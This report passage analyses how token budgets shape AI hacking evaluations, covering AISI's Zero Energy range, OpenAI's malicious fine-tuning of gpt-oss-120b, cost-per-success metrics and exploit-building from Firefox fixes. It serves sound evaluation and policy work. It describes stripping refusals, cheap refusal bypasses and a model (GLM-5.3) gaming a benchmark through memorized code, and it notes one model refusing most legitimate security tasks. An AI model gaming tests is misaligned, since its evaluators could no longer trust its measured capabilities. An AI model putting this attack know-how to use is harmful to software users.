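The newest result comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier ranges, planted no weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three are closed models of undisclosed size.

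GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to AISI's technical paper, as reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429.

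GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, but the 50-million-token limit from the March study would have cut its success rate to 50% or less by stopping the other runs too early. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it would almost certainly have scored zero.

The range was easier to attack than a well-defended company's network in some respects. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, no human or AI team was there to respond to the intrusion, one Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and a router configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks. They matter much less for the point about budgets, because a typical run needed more than 70 million tokens even with these advantages.

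### What evaluators would publish

The simplest proposal is for evaluators to state the budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources reporting scores on their benchmarks, including company documents, papers and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a cost limit. Readers of such scores cannot tell whether a model failed because it was incapable or because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to report how many answers the model could submit, what feedback it received and whether its budget went to one long run or several short ones.

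AISI, Brown, and McFadyen and colleagues all want evaluators to publish the whole curve as well. This takes less extra work than it may seem, because one set of long runs contains the results for every smaller budget. The evaluator records how much of the budget each run had used when it succeeded, then calculates the score at any lower limit. Kassianik and colleagues built their hacking evaluation this way, setting a maximum cost and reading off the success rate at every cost below it. They did not tell the agents about the limit. An agent that knew the limit might have paced itself to suit it, and the early part of a long run would then not have shown what a short run could do.

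Some evaluations cannot cover the whole range of budgets, so AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget". It would look for the point where more compute no longer increases the set of tasks a model can complete. Below that point, a low score might only mean that the evaluator used too little compute. AISI has not published a general figure, and there may be no single figure, since the point would depend on the model and the length of the tasks. A plateau can also be misleading, because a model that completes no new tasks between 5 million and 10 million tokens may be partway through tasks that take 30 million.

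Brown's proposal goes furthest because it concerns release decisions. Brown wants AI companies to update their preparedness frameworks, which set out which capabilities require which safeguards, to account for realistic use with large amounts of computing. Suppose a company required extra safeguards for any model that solved at least 20% of a set of expert hacking tasks. AISI's example model, which solves 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, would reach that threshold at about 14 million. Whether the model needed extra safeguards would therefore depend on the token budget used in testing, which the rule did not specify.

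Even with a curve of capability against inference budget, someone still has to decide which budget the risk threshold refers to, and that requires a view about who the attackers are and what they can spend. Publishing the curve makes this choice visible and lets others disagree with it, but a developer that wants to release a model can still pick a convenient budget.

### Money and time

Evaluators often cannot get the computing power or model access that such tests require. In July 2026, testers told Axios that developers sometimes gave them days to study a new model, instead of the weeks they once had (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, and larger tests were becoming too expensive. AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks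 may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). By August, some evaluations of frontier models needed hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026).

For the hacking tests described above, time and access look like bigger obstacles than money. Five runs on each of 71 tasks, at an average of $10 per run, cost about $3,550 per model. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at the median price cost about $2,000. But the 71-task runs, 355 in total, could use up to 50 million tokens each, or nearly 18 billion altogether, which is far too many for a shared and restricted connection. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, so long runs can fit into a short testing period if the developer gives enough access. However, few testers have AISI's standing with developers or five months to build a range.

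Evaluators can also run fewer trials by stopping once they have learned enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that keeps repeating a task while the estimate is uncertain and stops once it is precise or stable. In an example with 200 tasks and 10 planned repeats, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the trials without changing the overall conclusions. It does not shorten individual runs. It is also designed to be cautious about stopping when a model's success rate is close to zero, because rare successes matter most there, so it will probably remove the fewest trials on dangerous tasks that a model nearly always fails. AISI is also working on ways to use runs that need little compute to forecast results that would need much more.

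A tester who has a model's weights avoids the caps on access. But before release, only the developer has the weights, so outside testers depend on its cooperation. Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights if a tester finds a dangerous capability afterward.

### How much carries over to small models

AISI's budget studies and its Zero Energy test covered closed frontier models, so none of the figures above, including the 8% of late successes and the rise from 2 hours to 14, comes from a small open-weight model. They may not apply to one, because AISI found that older and weaker models gained less from large budgets. On the 32-step range, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, levelled off at a low score. The 32-billion-parameter model in Wei and colleagues' study stopped improving after 40 rounds.

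The token budget used in testing could also affect estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best hacking models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. Neither of these open-weight models is small. If newer closed models make better use of large budgets than open-weight ones, the gap would be wider at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

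Results on tasks other than hacking suggest that large open-weight models can use long budgets but may use them less efficiently. On circuit-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra (34.5 million against 11.2 million) but scored lower (0.48 against 0.75). In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which asks agents to write tasks for training other models, the large open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 0.18 with 45 minutes and 0.54 with 180. The extra time let it try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty. An evaluator who had only the 45-minute score could not have told how much Kimi K3 would improve with more time.

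The method can be applied to models of any size, and it is cheaper for open-weight models. At the list price AISI used for DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per 100 million tokens, all 355 hacking runs at the full 50 million tokens would cost about $210. The same runs should cost no more with a model under 30 billion parameters, so its developer could afford to test before release whether its capability stays flat as the token budget grows.

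## The case that extra inference adds little danger to a weaker model

Some researchers expect extra inference to make a weaker model only slightly more dangerous, for two main reasons. Attackers have to pay for inference even when the weights are free, and a model that lacks a skill may fail for the same reason on every attempt. The cost argument is strongest for very large models, so for small ones the case depends mostly on the skill argument.

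### The weights are free but the computing is not

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the argument about cost. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which models improve mainly by using more inference on each task, while the underlying trained models improve slowly or not at all. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rough formula for the computing a model uses over its lifetime. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is

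total computing ≈ *N* × *D* + *d* × *N* × *I*

The developer of an open-weight model pays for training, the cost of which is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Users pay for inference, the cost of which depends on the model's size, the number of tasks they give it and the number of tokens it uses per task. If the model needs 100 times as many tokens per task to reach a given level of skill, users pay 100 times as much per task. They would prefer a model that reached the same level through training, because the developer would already have covered that cost. Ord concludes that heavy reliance on inference would somewhat reduce both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models.

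The effect depends on how many tasks the user has. If extra inference raises the cost of a task from one cent to one dollar, a fraud operation with a million tasks would pay $1 million instead of $10,000, but an attacker with 20 tasks would pay $20 instead of 20 cents. Ord makes an exception for attackers who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, because extra inference lets more models reach the necessary level. Ord therefore thinks some misuse risks could rise even if open-weight models matter less overall. This exception was missing from the discussion of open weights in the February 2025 version, and Ord added it in October.

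Ord also points out that many ways of using more inference plateau, and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research and engineering. The February version gives the example of a model at the level of GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model from 2023, which might waste most of the computing if it ran with 100,000 times the usual inference.

In April 2026, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, applied the argument about cost to Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It argued that an attacker would need a good scaffold and a lot of hardware as well as the weights. Its guesses, which it warned readers not to treat as fact, were that a model of this class might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100 chips, at a cost of around $10,000 a day. The post is still right that far more people can download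 such a model than can run it.

This barrier mostly disappears for small models. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters, well above this report's rough limit for a small model, but it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip and uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Almost any serious attacker could afford to run either model for days, so the main question is whether the extra computing would achieve anything.

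### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term malicious fine-tuning for the method, in which the developer acts as the attacker and trains the model to be as dangerous as possible. The researchers work at OpenAI and used its training systems. They fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models.

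"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. A budget of $1 million would be about 28,000 times the $36 that Wei and colleagues allowed. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train the released model much further.

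The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that succeed. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general ability. It then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The team also compared the biology version with three larger open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

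| Biology test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice answers about obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
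| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

On both tests of laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model scored below the threshold OpenAI had set from human experts' results. The model did about as well as o3 on average on four more tests, which SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run.

Fine-tuning achieved even less in hacking. On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the version fine-tuned for hacking scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. The original had never refused a hacking task, so removing refusals could not help. The browser hardly helped either, as the model did not try to use it in 74% of runs and found useful information in only 4%.

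OpenAI also ran the models on five cyber ranges, with 30 trials each. All of them, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but the model card reports none. A model that fails all 30 trials on one range could still have a true success rate of up to about 10% there, at 95% confidence, though failure on all five ranges makes a rate that high less likely.

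### What more inference added

The team then tested whether extra inference could make up the difference. Outside reviewers had asked for some of this work, including plots of how scores change with the number of trials.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues tried majority voting, in which many copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer is chosen. More votes did not raise the score on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the only test for which they report voting results. One likely reason is that voting removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always choose the wrong one.

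On hacking tasks, the team let the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. This gave only minor gains, perhaps because the model had the same weaknesses when judging steps as when proposing them. The team also trained the model on successful runs by a precursor of o3, which did not help. None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model level with o3.

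Training on a stronger model's successes helped gpt-oss-120b less than similar training helped Zhuo and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which gained a lot. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively to work as an agent, so there may have been less left to teach it. If so, a developer that trains its model thoroughly before release leaves attackers less to gain from cheap improvements.

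Wallace and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures in hacking came from the model's weaknesses as an agent rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. A model that consistently makes these errors will not improve much by trying again.

These experiments measured what more inference added to an already generous budget. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and the capture-the-flag scores already allowed for 12 attempts. Below that level, inference made a large difference. The model card gives scores for both gpt-oss models at a low and a high reasoning setting, which mainly changes how long the model thinks before it answers:

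| Benchmark | 120b, low | 120b, high | 20b, low | 20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, no tools) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 37.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, no tools) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 56.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 47.9% | 62.4% | 37.4% | 60.7% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 53.0% | 57.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, the small model at its high setting beat the larger one at its low setting, so longer thinking can sometimes make up for less training. HealthBench scores hardly changed, as in AISI's study of newer closed models. An evaluator who tested a small model only at its low setting could not use OpenAI's study to conclude that more inference would add little.

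### Three hundred and sixty-seven attempts

An attacker could also simply try again until something works. Wallace and colleagues plotted pass@k for the professional capture-the-flag exercises and estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of them. They fitted this formula:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

As before, *p* is the success rate of one attempt. The exponent *α* accounts for similarity between attempts by counting *k* attempts as only *k*^*α* independent ones. If *α* is 0.5, for example, 100 attempts count as 10. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

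In a figure caption, they instead use a 50% level, which they call professional human performance, and say that reaching it would take "hundreds" of attempts. This does not quite fit the formula. Moving from 75% to 50% halves the number of independent attempts required, so the model would need at most 184 actual attempts, or about 92 if *α* were 0.5. The figure of 367 applies only to the 75% level.

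Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and there are good reasons for caution. If the curve comes from the 16 runs per exercise described in the model card, 367 attempts is more than 20 times the number measured. The formula also gives every exercise the same *p*, but the model may solve some exercises on the first try and never solve others. An attacker with one target might therefore need far fewer than 367 attempts or might never succeed.

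They think well-resourced attackers could make this many attempts in a sandbox, such as when searching open-source code for flaws. At the list price AISI used for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much larger model, 367 attempts of one million tokens each would cost about $4.40. But they expect the number of attempts to deter attackers who want to go unnoticed on live systems. If each attempt had a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker would have only a 2.5% chance of making 367 attempts without raising one.

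The strongest argument against assuming a very large inference budget is that each additional success may take so many attempts that the defender is likely to notice. This can be true even if the model's capability does not level off. The argument applies to attacks on defended live systems, but not to a flaw that an attacker finds offline and then uses once.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's release decision depended on both what gpt-oss-120b could do and what it would add to existing technology, known as its marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues emphasized marginal risk more than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. The baseline could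 be a world without AI, the technology of an earlier year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss-120b might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. When the paper appeared at a conference in 2026, they described the net new harm from the release as "limited".

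The same reasoning may apply even more strongly to a small model today. An attacker who can pay for thousands of attempts with a small model can usually pay for fewer attempts with a large open-weight one, which is likely to succeed more often, so the small model adds almost nothing to what they can do. It adds more for someone who has only a personal computer and does not want to rent hardware or use a hosted service that keeps records.

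Small models also seem to have less dangerous capability for an attacker to unlock. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from open-weight models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and tested them on biochemical and hacking tasks. Removing the safeguards released more dangerous capability in larger models. The models came from two older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the results are better evidence of how models of the same generation compare than of how capable a small model can become.

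The weakness of marginal risk is that small steps can add up. Suppose a model becomes unacceptably dangerous when it scores 50% on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 30%. If each new release improves on the best existing one by three points, the seventh will score 51%. Each of the seven developers could truthfully report that its model added very little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach a high or critical level without any one large jump, and say that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk.

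The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised the same concern, which it calls "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers do not share a common baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently state whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

The baseline changed even during OpenAI's study. At first the team compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. Part of the reassurance therefore came from other companies' releases. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach for relying on a baseline that keeps changing, and notes that DeepSeek and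 Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

Evaluators also have to measure marginal risk at a stated inference budget. Two models that score the same on one attempt may score very differently on 300. If the new model makes better use of extra attempts, comparing the models on one attempt won't show the risk it adds.

### What a stronger test might have found

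OpenAI's study may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds, although earlier research had shown that agents can do better when they track their progress and delegate parts of the work to other agents. A better scaffold could plausibly fix many of the failures they saw, such as mistakes with tools and poor use of time. Wei and colleagues got clear gains from redesigned scaffolds, as did Fan and colleagues. One outside reviewer recommended sampling many answers and picking the best on every evaluation, but OpenAI declined because it expected little further gain.

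The training data was limited too, with many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker might also restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out or reduced in the original training data, but the team found some evidence that this would not quickly improve the model. OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of undisclosed size, did not have its biology data reduced in the same way, yet it did no better on biology tests once the team had removed its refusals.

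Another objection is that the team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher. That would make the marginal risk from gpt-oss-120b look even smaller, which strengthens OpenAI's argument for releasing it. But it would also mean that the absolute risk was higher, because the open-weight models already available were more dangerous than the study suggested.

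METR (2025), an outside group, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, all except the one to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot calculate how close gpt-oss-120b came to that level. OpenAI also did not ask METR to assess the risk from attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or from a company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then releases the result.

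The models in the study are also old for the field. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below "High" in hacking. A year later OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model of undisclosed size, as "High", according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, could compete directly with closed frontier models, though he was describing general ability and not hacking in particular (Willison, 2026). These newer models make the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b smaller than it was at release. They also make its flat results weak evidence about a new model of the same size, which may have better training and fewer of the habits that made extra attempts useless. Wallace and colleagues thought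 it possible that even small open-weight models would reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

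## The case for judging risk by what a successful attack costs

Some researchers estimate what a successful attack costs and then ask who would pay that much. They do this because a test with a small default budget can miss a capability that a few more dollars would have revealed, while a test with the largest budget an evaluator can afford can produce a success that no attacker would find worth the money. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) called for economic metrics in tests of hacking ability and more realistic models of how attackers behave. Irregular has since proposed a specific metric.

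### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of runs that succeed. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, then

cost per success = *c* / *p*

A model that succeeds in 1% of runs sounds incapable. But if each run costs $1, an attacker who can keep trying will spend about $100 on average before one works. Irregular gives two results from what it calls a state-of-the-art model:

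| Task | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network using a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Most of this money is spent on failed runs. A successful run stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed one tends to continue to its limit, which was 100 steps on the first task and 1,000 on the second. On the second task, a successful run cost $7.15. If every success came before a run had cost $15, an attacker who stopped each run at that point would pay about $350 per success instead of $965. The cost per success therefore depends partly on the step limit the evaluator chose.

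The cost per success can also be much less certain than it looks. A success rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If the figure comes from those runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21% at 95% confidence, and the true cost per success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Even if the rate is exactly right, an attacker with $965 to spend has only about a 64% chance of success and would need about $2,850 for a 95% chance.

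If a model never succeeds, evaluators have no cost per success to report. Irregular wants them to say how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If the money paid for many independent runs, and all *n* of them failed, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*, and therefore that the cost per success is above about a third of the total spent. That minimum is about $3,300 after spending $10,000 and about 67 cents after spending $2.

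Irregular suggests that evaluators base their spending limit on what the relevant attackers can afford, and add a margin in case an attacker has a better scaffold. It also recommends reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, since prices change.

### Why the price falls and then rises

The cost per success depends on how long each run may last. With a very low limit, almost every run ends before the model can finish, so the few successes are expensive. Raising the limit produces more successes and lowers the cost of each. Eventually, in most of the runs still going, the model has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve, and continuing those runs adds cost without adding successes. AISI and Irregular each found this pattern when they plotted the cost per success on some of their difficult tasks.

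AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million shows how large the effect can be. At the lower limit, a success takes 20 runs on average, or 40 million tokens. At the higher limit, it takes 3.3 runs, or about 167 million tokens. The second figure is an upper bound, because successful runs stop early. To estimate by how much, suppose that the success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, as AISI found, and that this pattern also holds a little below 2 million tokens:

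| Token limit per run | Success rate | Tokens per success if every run reaches the limit | Tokens per success if successful runs stop early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 1.3% | 93 million | 93 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 57 million | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | 129 million |

A successful attack takes the fewest tokens on average when each run is limited to about 3 million. An attacker who can retry freely would choose short runs and could run many at once. With only one attempt, they would instead choose the longest run they could afford, even though it uses tokens less efficiently.

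This comparison can mislead because AISI's success rates are averages over many tasks. If a model with a 5% average always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, repeating short runs will only solve the same easy tasks again. Short runs might never solve the tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens, however many an attacker paid for. An attacker who will accept any target can take the cheap successes, but one who needs a particular target has to know what attacking it would cost, and a benchmark average doesn't show that. Evaluators should therefore also publish the cost per success for each task.

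Wasting tokens also costs little when they are cheap. At the list price AISI used for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 40 million tokens cost about 48 cents and 167 million cost about $2. With Claude Opus 4.5, the same amounts would cost about $34 and $142. The success rates in AISI's example may not apply to either model, but someone using a cheap open-weight model has little reason to find the most efficient limit.

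### Hacking exercises for less than a dollar

Kassianik and colleagues applied this kind of pricing to many models. They gave each model the 39 professional capture-the-flag tasks in their version of Cybench, ran every task three times, and stopped any run that reached a spending limit, usually $2.10. They published the cost of each solved task, shown here for five models. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a large open-weight model, and the others are closed models of undisclosed size.

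| Model | Spending limit per run | Success rate | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.42 | $0.14 |

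The last column corrects for an unusual choice in the published figures. Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all 117 runs, which span three rounds of testing, by the average number of tasks solved per round, out of 39. Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 must cover all three rounds, because spread over 39 runs it would be $2.43 per run, which is above the limit. By Irregular's definition, the cost per success is about a third of the published figure.

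The average also understates the cost of the harder tasks. The $0.80 result for DeepSeek V4 Flash comes from the same runs as the $2.10 result, but counts only successes that cost $0.80 or less. Raising the limit to $2.10 cost another $18.45 and brought 12 more successes, at $1.54 each, more than four times the average cost per success at the lower limit. The gain of about 10 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 17 points, so it is fairly certain that the higher limit increases the success rate, but the cost of each extra success remains uncertain.

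Models with cheaper tokens did not always cost less per success. DeepSeek V4 Flash used its tools about 145 times per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and cost slightly more per success at the same $2.10 limit. Kassianik and colleagues call DeepSeek V4 Flash the most cost-efficient model, but that holds only if its result at $0.80 is compared with GPT-5.5's at $2.10, and the comparison leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol.

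GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success because it refused 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal ends a run almost immediately, at almost no cost. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which is reasonable for measuring what a customer gets from a hosted model. When they ran Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, it scored 87.2%, though other conditions may also have changed between the two tests. For an open-weight model, counting refusals as failures would make the cost estimate depend on a safeguard that attackers can remove. DeepSeek V4 Flash never refused, so its figures do not have this problem.

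GLM 4.7 Flash, with about 30 billion parameters, is probably the only model in the study that has downloadable weights and is close to this report's definition of small. It solved 25.6% of the tasks. Kassianik and colleagues do not give its cost, but a run could cost no more than about $2.10, so a success cost at most about $8.20 on average. The average covers tasks of very different difficulty, so an attacker could not necessarily solve a given task for $8.20.

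All of these prices may be too low for a new target, because Cybench's tasks are public and a model may have seen them in training. A model that remembers a solution needs fewer tokens to solve the task. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this on their defensive benchmark but not on Cybench. There, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned between 50% and 55% of the points on the defensive benchmark from the text of the questions, without looking at any evidence.

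Irregular found a similar problem with GLM-5.3, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). When the firm had the model look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the memorized code gave an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found, so the true cost of a successful attack could be slightly or much higher than measured. Private tasks reduce the risk of memorization, and Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a set that the firm keeps secret and designs to avoid overlap with public exercises.

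Kassianik and colleagues also tested whether spending more on inference helps defenders as much as attackers. In their defensive benchmark, a model investigates recorded attacks by searching logs. Doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. They conclude that this work depends more on disciplined tool use than on the amount of compute.

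That result is weak evidence. At the $2.10 limit, the model spent an average of $0.47 per question, and no answer that earned points cost more than $0.80. A separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 runs at the higher spending limit, so some runs may have ended before they could use the extra money. GPT-5.5, however, gained 6.9 points from spending beyond $0.80. It is too early to conclude that extra inference favours attackers over defenders.

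### A browser exploit for about $1,000

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, gives a cost for attacks on software that people actually use. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, publishes a security fix in its source code, users may not receive it until a later release. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. The study tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this by itself.

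GLM-5.3 ran offline for up to 48 hours, with only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. An attack counted as a success if a web page the model built could take a file from the computer of anyone who visited it. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

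GLM-5.3 is not a small model, since even GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A model under 30 billion parameters would cost less to run, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would succeed.

The $1,000 also excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment, or nearly $17,000 for each of six versions. An attacker would have to repeat some of this preparation but could reuse it for later releases. If they needed all of it and attacked 50 weekly releases in a row, the average would fall to about $2,900 per release. These figures cover only computing, not the time and skill an attacker would need to build the environment.

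Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But knowing the amount spent makes the failure much more informative, because an attacker with the same model and method would have to be willing to lose that much.

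Defenders can raise these prices too. The successful attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, and they expect the fix to make later attacks harder. The $1,000 price therefore applies to six particular versions.

Closed models can do comparable work. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model of undisclosed size, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox security fixes. A lone operator could turn a month of fixes into exploits for "a few thousand dollars", according to the Anthropic study quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*. The prices in the two studies are only roughly comparable because the goals and conditions differed, but they do not suggest that the open-weight model made the attack much cheaper.

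However, the open-weight model is easier to misuse. Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals. Even when GLM-5.3 refuses, overcoming the refusal should be cheap. The lowest bypass rate Fasano and colleagues measured was 64%. At that rate, an attacker would need an average of 1.6 tries if each try were independent.

Cost per success also provides a unit for measuring marginal risk. Irregular points out that a model would change the risk even if its only effect were to cut the price of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000. Two models with the same final success rate could therefore add very different amounts of risk.

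### Who would pay

A price means little until it is compared with what the attacker gains. Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple model of this in May 2025, which lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises as:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

Firefox has about 200 million users. An attacker who had paid $1,000 and reached 0.001% of them, or 2,000 people, would break even at 50 cents per victim. The attacker would have to reach those users before they got the fix, and would have other expenses, such as getting people to visit the page. But an attack with this many potential victims can be worthwhile even if each one brings in very little.

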